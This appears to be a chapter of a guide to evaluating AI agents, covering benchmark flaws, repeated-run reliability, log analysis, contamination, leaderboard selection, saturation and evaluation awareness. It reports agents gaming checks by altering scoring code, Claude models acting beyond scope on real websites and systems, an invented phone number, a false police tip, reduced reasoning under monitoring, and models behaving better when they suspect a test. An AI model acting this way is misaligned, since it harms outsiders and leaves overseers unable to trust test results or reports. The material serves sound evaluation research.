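The housing office's hypothetical assistant only writes replies, so staff can score it by reading them. If the office later let it book repair visits, it would be an agent. Staff would then also have to check the booking system for the right visit, because the assistant could confirm a visit without booking it correctly.

τ-bench, a customer service benchmark from the company Sierra, shows what an agent test adds to a set of questions. In its airline tasks, the environment is a database of bookings and a customer played by a language model. The agent has tools for looking up and changing bookings, and a scaffold passes its requests to the database and returns the results. A budget limits how many steps, how many tokens or how much time an agent can use. When the agent stops, the harness compares the database with the state that the correct actions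 would have produced. This accepts any route to the right result, but it also ignores anything the agent did along the way that left no trace in the database.

### Faulty tasks and faulty checks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, explain that an agent test can fail by lacking either task validity or outcome validity. A test has task validity if the agents that can complete the task are exactly those with the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the runs that pass its check are exactly those in which the agent completed the task.

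CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites, had one fault of each kind. In one type of attack, the agent had to make a website contact a certain server, but agents could contact the server themselves and pass without attacking anything. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%. For another type, the check looked for a command in the database's log but did not confirm that the command had run. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

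τ-bench's best-known flaw fits either description. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all therefore passes 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The housing office would have the same problem if a tenant asked for a visit to a home outside the city. Checking only that no visit was booked would give full marks to an agent that had crashed, so the check should also require an explanation to the tenant.

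Zhu and colleagues measured similar effects elsewhere:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and an AI judge accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
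| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. The SWE-Lancer result is the score a cheating agent could get, and it doesn't show that published scores were inflated that much. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that agents had written. The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so the agent would have had to complete all 13 to gain that much.

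Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Their checklist recommends keeping agents away from the answers, clearing the environment between tasks, freezing it at release, and writing a program that solves each task to prove it can be solved. Evaluators should also run an agent that does nothing, which takes minutes and would have exposed the τ-bench flaw. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to agents that try to improve published scientific models. The agents can't see the final test data, a separate agent calculates the scores, and another reads every run for signs of gaming.

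### Success over repeated runs

An agent that completes a task on 30% of its runs can look excellent or useless, depending on how evaluators count. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, there are two common measures over k runs:

- **At least one success (pass@k):** 1 − (1 − p)^k
- **Success every time (pass^k):** p^k

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of eight independent runs, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 94%, and the chance that all eight succeed is 0.007%. The first measure suits work that someone can check easily, such as a program with good tests, because the user can keep whichever attempt worked. It also suits tests of dangerous abilities, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. The second suits customer service, where every failure reaches a customer.

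Averaging over runs makes a score more precise, but it hides how the failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of all runs. The first always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so it passes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. The second has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, so on average it passes only 43% of the tasks eight times in a row. The first agent is much easier to use, because staff can learn which tasks not to give it.

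Evaluators have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into p^k tends to overestimate them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fraction of all possible sets of k completed runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds on nine of ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate for five successes in a row is 50%, compared with 59% from 0.9^5.

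### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied the reliability of agents themselves, as distinct from the reliability of an evaluation. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them with twelve metrics:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs.
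- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with further runs to test reworded tasks, format changes and deliberate tool failures.

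Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate) and safety improved noticeably. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

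The slow rise partly reflects how the researchers built the overall score. For each task, they calculate the consistency of results as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time becomes more useful, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0. The overall score also excludes safety, which improved, and includes two robustness measures on which most models were already near the maximum. The researchers reasonably leave safety out because averaging could hide rare disasters.

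Current agents often fail at tasks they have completed in other runs, and this is the more useful finding for a buyer. Even this rests on two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so a buyer should run each of its own tasks several times.

### Budgets and infrastructure

Harness settings can change the score on a single question, and an agent's longer runs have more points at which those settings can affect the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which cybersecurity agents' performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens they used. At that rate, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount to performance, so a score applies only to the token budget at which it was measured. When a time limit cuts runs short, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy.

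Tools also affect how well agents perform. In other studies that Kirgis and colleagues cite, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some tests, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%.

As with prompts, the right budget depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Stopping an agent early understates the most it can do, but a test of how it will perform for a company should use the budget that company will give it. Evaluators should therefore report the budget with the score and, where possible, test at several budgets to see whether the score is still rising.

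### Why a pass needs reading

An agent's log contains its instructions, its actions, the results its tools returned, its final submission and the grade. Log analysis means studying these records systematically, not just the grade. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents passed by finding answers online, using later versions of a program that already contained the fix, or altering the code that scored them. Other runs reached a correct result through steps that would be unacceptable in real use.

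Logs can also expose faults in the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an official τ-bench scaffold included actual test items among its worked examples, which the researchers discovered only after evaluating the agent. Evaluators need to read the logs of failed runs too, because a pass rate alone can make refusals look like a lack of ability. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), an AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts found a model that had refused about 30% of its tasks.

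Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the approach on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often. AI judges then examined the logs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. These faults had caused some agents to fail despite acting correctly. With the faulty tasks removed, agents passed an average of 40.0% of tasks on all five runs, up from 20.8%.

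Part of that rise could come from the search itself, because removing tasks that agents fail raises scores even if some of those tasks are hard but not faulty. But a separate audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including many of the same ones, so the benchmark clearly had serious faults.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly equal scores for passing all five runs. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but a buyer would want to know about a difference that large.

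A clever shortcut should count as a success if it will also exist in real use and the user would accept it, but not merely because it produces the right result. An answer copied from a website about the benchmark meets neither condition. A practical objection to reading long logs is that it costs money and usually requires an AI judge, which makes its own mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a few logs closely is often more informative than doing extra runs. They recommend checking the judge's labels against people's labels and comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If nearly all shortcuts occur in failed runs, they have hardly inflated the score.

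Log analysis can also miss incidents when evaluators leave relevant logs out of the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The scan found three, but it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, and the company later found a fourth case in those. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

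### Tests connected to the live internet

In those four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Evaluators therefore need to test the isolation before they run an agent.

Some tests used the internet deliberately. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. These included submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports one case in which a model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages sent a false tip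 to a police site.

Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. AISI no longer enables it by default in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

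Testing agents offline protects outsiders, stops agents from looking up answers and keeps tasks from breaking when websites change, as happened with OSWorld. But a simulated website contains only the obstacles its designers thought of.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers test agents in real settings, despite the risks and disorder, to see what a benchmark would miss. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) calls a test an "open-world evaluation" if it has most of five features: a real setting, a long and complex task, very few tasks, human help with incidental obstacles, and close reading of the logs instead of a single score.

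In their own trial, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking on Apple's review. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The other was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

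The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that checked only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed both problems.

An open-world evaluation lacks much of what makes a benchmark useful. Other teams can't repeat it exactly because websites and review procedures change. A handful of runs is too few to rank agents, and it provides little evidence of how often an agent would succeed, since one that completes a task only one time in ten could still pass a single trial. People who help an agent also have to decide which obstacles were its own fault. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that treating the software crash as incidental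 was a judgement call.

In such a trial, the housing office could let the agent arrange a few real repairs while an officer approves each booking. The officer might discover that tenants change their minds halfway through or that contractors don't update their calendars. Staff could then add those problems to a simulated booking system and test the agent on them many times without sending a real contractor to the wrong address.

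## Leaked questions, selective reporting, saturation and models that recognise tests

A sound test can stop being informative even if nobody changes it. Its questions may leak into training data, developers may publish only their best results, or the strongest models may all score near the top. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on test items or their answers. Suppose 20% of a test's items leaked into a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its developer would report a score of 67% (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60), but the model would score about 60% on new questions. A competing model that wasn't trained on the leaked items and scored 65% would rank lower despite being better.

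The simplest leak is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's makers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and have since fixed the error.

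Developers usually filter copies of test items out of training data by looking for shared text, such as 13 words in a row. This misses paraphrases and may also miss the other traces that *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that would teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording differs. They used software to find passages close in meaning and language models to check the closest matches. All the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

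The researchers call these shares lower bounds because they checked only the closest matches. But false matches could inflate the shares. If 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly counted as matches, about 63% of problems with 100 candidates each would appear to have a duplicate. Some overlap is also hard to object to. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a task any programming course might cover.

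Their training experiments are more informative. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model did not improve on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, which suggests that it had learned to answer MuSR's kind of question rather than to reason better in general. However, Olmo 3 scored near chance on TrueDetective, so that test could have missed an improvement. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10–11 points. They found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows how much contamination could raise scores but does not show that published MuSR scores are inflated.

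Training on many questions in the test's format can produce a similar gain even if none of them are leaked. This isn't strictly contamination, but it has the same effect on a comparison if only one developer does it.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Evaluators can look for leaks in several ways, and each can miss them:

| Method | What it needs | How it can miss a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Search for shared text | The training data | Paraphrases share too few words in a row |
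| Search for shared meaning | The training data and a judge to check matches | The data may be too large to search in full, and the judge makes mistakes |
| Compare the model's confidence on suspect and clean items | The probabilities the model gives to tokens | Later training can even out its confidence |
| Compare scores on old and newly written items | New items of equal difficulty | The leak may have raised scores on both |

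Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to rely on the last two. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models that they had deliberately contaminated. They trained a small model on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked answers, and checked whether each method could tell these questions from the other half. Several methods that use the model's probabilities reached an average AUC of about 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best reached 0.89, but using it requires knowing what the training data was like.

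The researchers then trained the model further on clean questions, rewarding it for correct answers. Every detection method became less accurate, but the model kept much of its unfair advantage. Its average lead over a model trained without leaked questions fell from 8.8 points to 5.0. When the researchers instead contaminated an advanced reasoning model in its last stage of training, almost every method did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so the methods could find little difference between those and the leaked ones.

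These were small models, and developers who leak questions by accident won't follow the same steps. But the results show that a model can pass every available check and still have an inflated score. Finding half a test set in the training data is strong evidence of a leak, but a check that finds nothing often shows only that the method couldn't detect one.

### Fresh, private and rotating test sets

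Preventing leaks is more reliable than detecting them. A fresh test uses questions written after a model's training ended, so that model can't have seen them, but models trained later may have. A private test lasts longer if its owner controls where the questions go, since sending them to a hosted model gives a copy to the company that runs it.

NIST is building a private testing service called AITE, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. According to the road map NIST (2026) published on July 24, data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a sequestered environment. NIST will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. AITE launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it over four phases and eventually run hundreds of tests.

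NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes its first three tests, which concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and warns against expecting similar results on new tasks. AITE is therefore not much use yet to someone choosing a chatbot. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can decline to take part.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a test's questions and answer key. Anyone could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public, but most of FrontierMath's problems were private, and many of its errors went uncorrected for about 19 months. The owner of a private test should at least let a few outside experts inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

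Users also need to know who has seen the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). In the original version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-back set. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI didn't have and 11% of those it did, whereas a leak would produce the opposite pattern. Eight problems are too few to establish whether a leak helped the model, but the comparison takes little effort and any private test could include one.

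Rotating tests replace some items at regular intervals, so leaked ones drop out, but scores from different versions may not be comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two versions of a measure from METR, a research group, that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Among the seven models with results on both, a model that scored twice as high as another on the old version scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series without adjusting for this change of scale could mistake it for a change in the pace of progress.

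Evaluators can correct for this by running the same models on both versions, if they use enough models. Costa estimates that 23–31 shared models would be enough to detect a 10% change of scale, but the comparisons in the study used six or seven.

### Reporting only the best results

Even if no test questions have leaked, a developer can mislead people by reporting only the benchmarks on which its model did well. If it compares its model with an equally good competitor on 20 benchmarks, its model will win about ten by chance, and it can announce only those. One warning sign is a benchmark that appeared in the developer's last announcement and is missing from the new one. Developers can avoid this problem by listing the benchmarks before running them and reporting every result.

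Developers can also choose among models. The best-known dispute over this concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its scores work much like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used data on about 2 million of these contests. The researchers found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of the researchers had submitted models from Cohere to the leaderboard, so they had an interest in its rules.

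Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer may test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also objected that the simulation's 100-point gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

The two numbers differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about whether the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would score about 10 points too high, which is close to Arena's estimate. A gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the ten scores. Luck can't produce such a spread with that many votes, so the versions would have to differ in how much users like them.

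Arena is therefore probably right that luck adds little once a model has thousands of votes. But its reply doesn't address how a company that can try 27 versions can also find the one that best suits Arena's voters, who may reward things that other users don't need. The software developer Simon Willison similarly criticised Arena's first response for skipping over the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but the best.

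Companies can also train on the leaderboard's data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all user prompts, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test, ArenaHard. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. That is a fair reason not to apply the number to the leaderboard itself, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on a test's typical prompts improves scores on that test.

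The researchers recommend publishing the score of every version, including private ones, and limiting each company to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but only full disclosure would show how many versions the company tried.

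### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how benchmarks stop separating the strongest models. They define a benchmark as saturated when its top models have statistically similar scores and are close to the highest score anyone can expect. They then calculated a saturation index for 60 text benchmarks, using the scores of the best and fifth-best models:

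R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 86%. The index is 0.86 (high) if the test is treated as having 20 questions, but 0.05 (low) if all 400 are used. When the researchers switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the overall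 ranking of benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant by itself, but it held up better when the analysis accounted for other features. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks written by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older.

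Akhtar and colleagues found that hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, and conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy to prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the risk, about one of those four would be saturated instead of two, and a sample that small can't reveal such a difference. Secrecy also protects only against leaks, so a private test can still saturate because models really have learned to do the task.

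#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. When it came out in November 2024, every model scored below 2%, according to Digital Applied (2026). Epoch AI later ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times to see how many it could solve at least once, and titled its analysis *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

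Some of that rise came from correcting faulty problems in June 2026, which raised all models' scores, but the corrections can't explain most of it. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the old Tier 4 in a single run, and Claude Fable 5 solved about 88% of the corrected version. OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain Fable 5's score either, because Anthropic makes that model.

FrontierMath now has little room left to separate models. According to systems-analysis.ru, it has 338 problems, so a model scoring 94% overall would miss only about 20. In June, Fable 5 led Tier 4 by about 10 points, or about four of that tier's 43 problems. Whether FrontierMath meets the full definition of saturation depends on how close together the other top models' scores are.

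Epoch AI also runs a collection of unsolved research problems. Mathematicians and specially written programs check proposed solutions. The answers can't leak because nobody has found them yet. But the collection can't replace an ordinary benchmark for comparing models, since most models may solve none of the problems.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates and published confidence intervals. They also want benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. If models have truly mastered the task, retirement is a good outcome. A developer may still keep the old test to catch new versions of its model that perform worse.

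### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most in tests of behaviour, because a model that follows rules only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Mathematics benchmarks are less affected, unless a model has a reason to do badly on purpose.

On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

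#### How evaluators measure it

Evaluators can easily check a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, but the absence of such remarks doesn't prove that the model didn't suspect a test, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

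Researchers can also use interpretability tools, which try to read what a model is representing internally as it works. Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had privately considered that it might be being tested, as reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. These tools can miss things too. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

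Anthropic used a stricter measure for Mythos 5.2, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96%, because the two figures come from different tests and considering the possibility of a test is much more common than acting on it. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

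The most direct method is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

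peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. Even so, a drop from 34% to 7% is large enough that developers should run the same comparison on many tasks before they rely on a good score.

#### What the 96% does and doesn't imply

The 96% covers cases where Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, which was reasonable because it was in one. The figure does not show that the model concluded it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. Interpreting it also requires knowing how often the model considers the same possibility in real use. If it does so just as often when working for customers, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but if it rarely does, the tests measured its behaviour in a situation that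 customers will seldom see.

Given this figure, evaluators cannot assume that the model took the test for real work, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. This already affects how experts interpret results. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during one of AISI's tests, newer models behaved better in similar experiments. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

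*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its victims were simulated, but the researchers found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The recommendation seems right, because a model that too readily decides its surroundings are fake could do the same in real use.

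Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by making them look more like real work, though a capable model may still detect small differences. They can measure how awareness of being tested affects behaviour by running the same tasks with and without cues that suggest a test. They can also check how the model behaves on real work after release. In the invented example, the housing office's test splits each letter into five separate questions, which no tenant would do. Staff could also send the assistant some whole letters through the normal inbox and compare its replies with those it writes to real tenants.

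## Testing more models and behaviours at lower cost

Fresh questions, repeated runs and tests with and without cues all make results more trustworthy, but they also cost money. The cost of an evaluation is roughly

items × runs per item × models × price per run + expert labour

Costs add up quickly on MLE-bench, in which agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running one model through the benchmark once costs about $5,500, or $73 per competition. At that price, comparing six models with three runs each costs about $99,000.

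### What evaluations cost now

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 per run. That paid for only one run of each task by each agent, and Hugging Face calculates that eight would cost about $320,000. The average also hides a wide range. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the cost of testing one agent once on each of the leaderboard's benchmarks, including these four:

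| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA (web browsing and files) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Most of the range in cost comes from the model's price and the scaffold's design. A more expensive agent isn't always better. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

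Published costs can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one 50-task run from its token counts and got $41.76, not the published $489.29. The difference came from how the leaderboard accounted for cached prompts, which providers charge less for.

Large suites of shorter questions are expensive too. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, some repeated three or five times, for 6,252 attempts per model. For the version it used in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported average costs per task from $0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Running Humanity's Last Exam alone on Fable 5 cost about $2,174, according to The Decoder.

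Grading can cost more than running the model. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 per paper. Grading the result cost $66 with a small AI model as the judge, but would have cost about $830 with o1. Human time is often the largest expense. To provide a human comparison for RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total.

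In the invented example, suppose each of the housing office's 800 replies cost five cents to generate. Generating them all would cost $40, while scoring them took about 27 hours of officers' time. A shorter test would save the office far more in labour than in computing.

### Why some items are worth more than others

Evaluators can shorten a test by dropping items that reveal little about the models. Item response theory shows which ones those are. Its simplest version has one parameter for each item, its difficulty b, and one for each model, its ability θ. The chance that the model gets the item right is

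P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b))

If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. To estimate abilities and difficulties, evaluators need a table showing which models passed which items. Software then adjusts the estimates until the predicted chances fit the table as well as possible.

An item is informative if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of a correct answer. The slope of the formula is P(1 − P), which is also the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. The information in an item is the slope squared divided by the variance, which leaves P(1 − P):

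| Item | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the model | 50% | 0.25 |
| One unit too easy | 73% | 0.197 |
| Two units too easy | 88% | 0.105 |
| Three units too easy | 95% | 0.045 |

Items that are too hard lose information at the same rate as items that are too easy. A matched item gives about five and a half times as much information as one that is three units too easy. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The standard error is 0.2 with 100 matched items, and reaching the same precision with the easy items would take about 550.

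When models answer the same items, this version of the theory ranks them in the same order as a count of correct answers would. The theory is more useful when models answer different items, because it can adjust for one model having had harder ones.

A common extension adds a discrimination parameter a, which measures how sharply an item separates weaker from stronger models. The exponent becomes −a(θ − b) and the information becomes a²P(1 − P), so an item with a = 2 can carry four times as much information as one with a = 1. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that the parameter could also reduce the harm from mislabelled items, since a wrong answer key tends to lower an item's discrimination.

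The theory makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that a single ability explains all the results. Desai and colleagues, who used the one-parameter version to compare benchmarks, warn that this probably isn't true of every benchmark they studied. The second is that, once a model's ability is known, its answer to one item doesn't help predict its answer to another. The housing office's questions break this assumption because five of them concern the same letter. The office also has only two models, far too few to estimate the difficulty of 400 questions.

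### Choosing the next item

An adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next question:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every item from earlier models' results.
2. Give the new model a starting ability, usually the average of the earlier models.
3. Choose the unused item that carries the most information at that ability. In the one-parameter version, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
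4. Run the item, score the answer and update the estimate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose earlier models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new model takes three items:

| Item's difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
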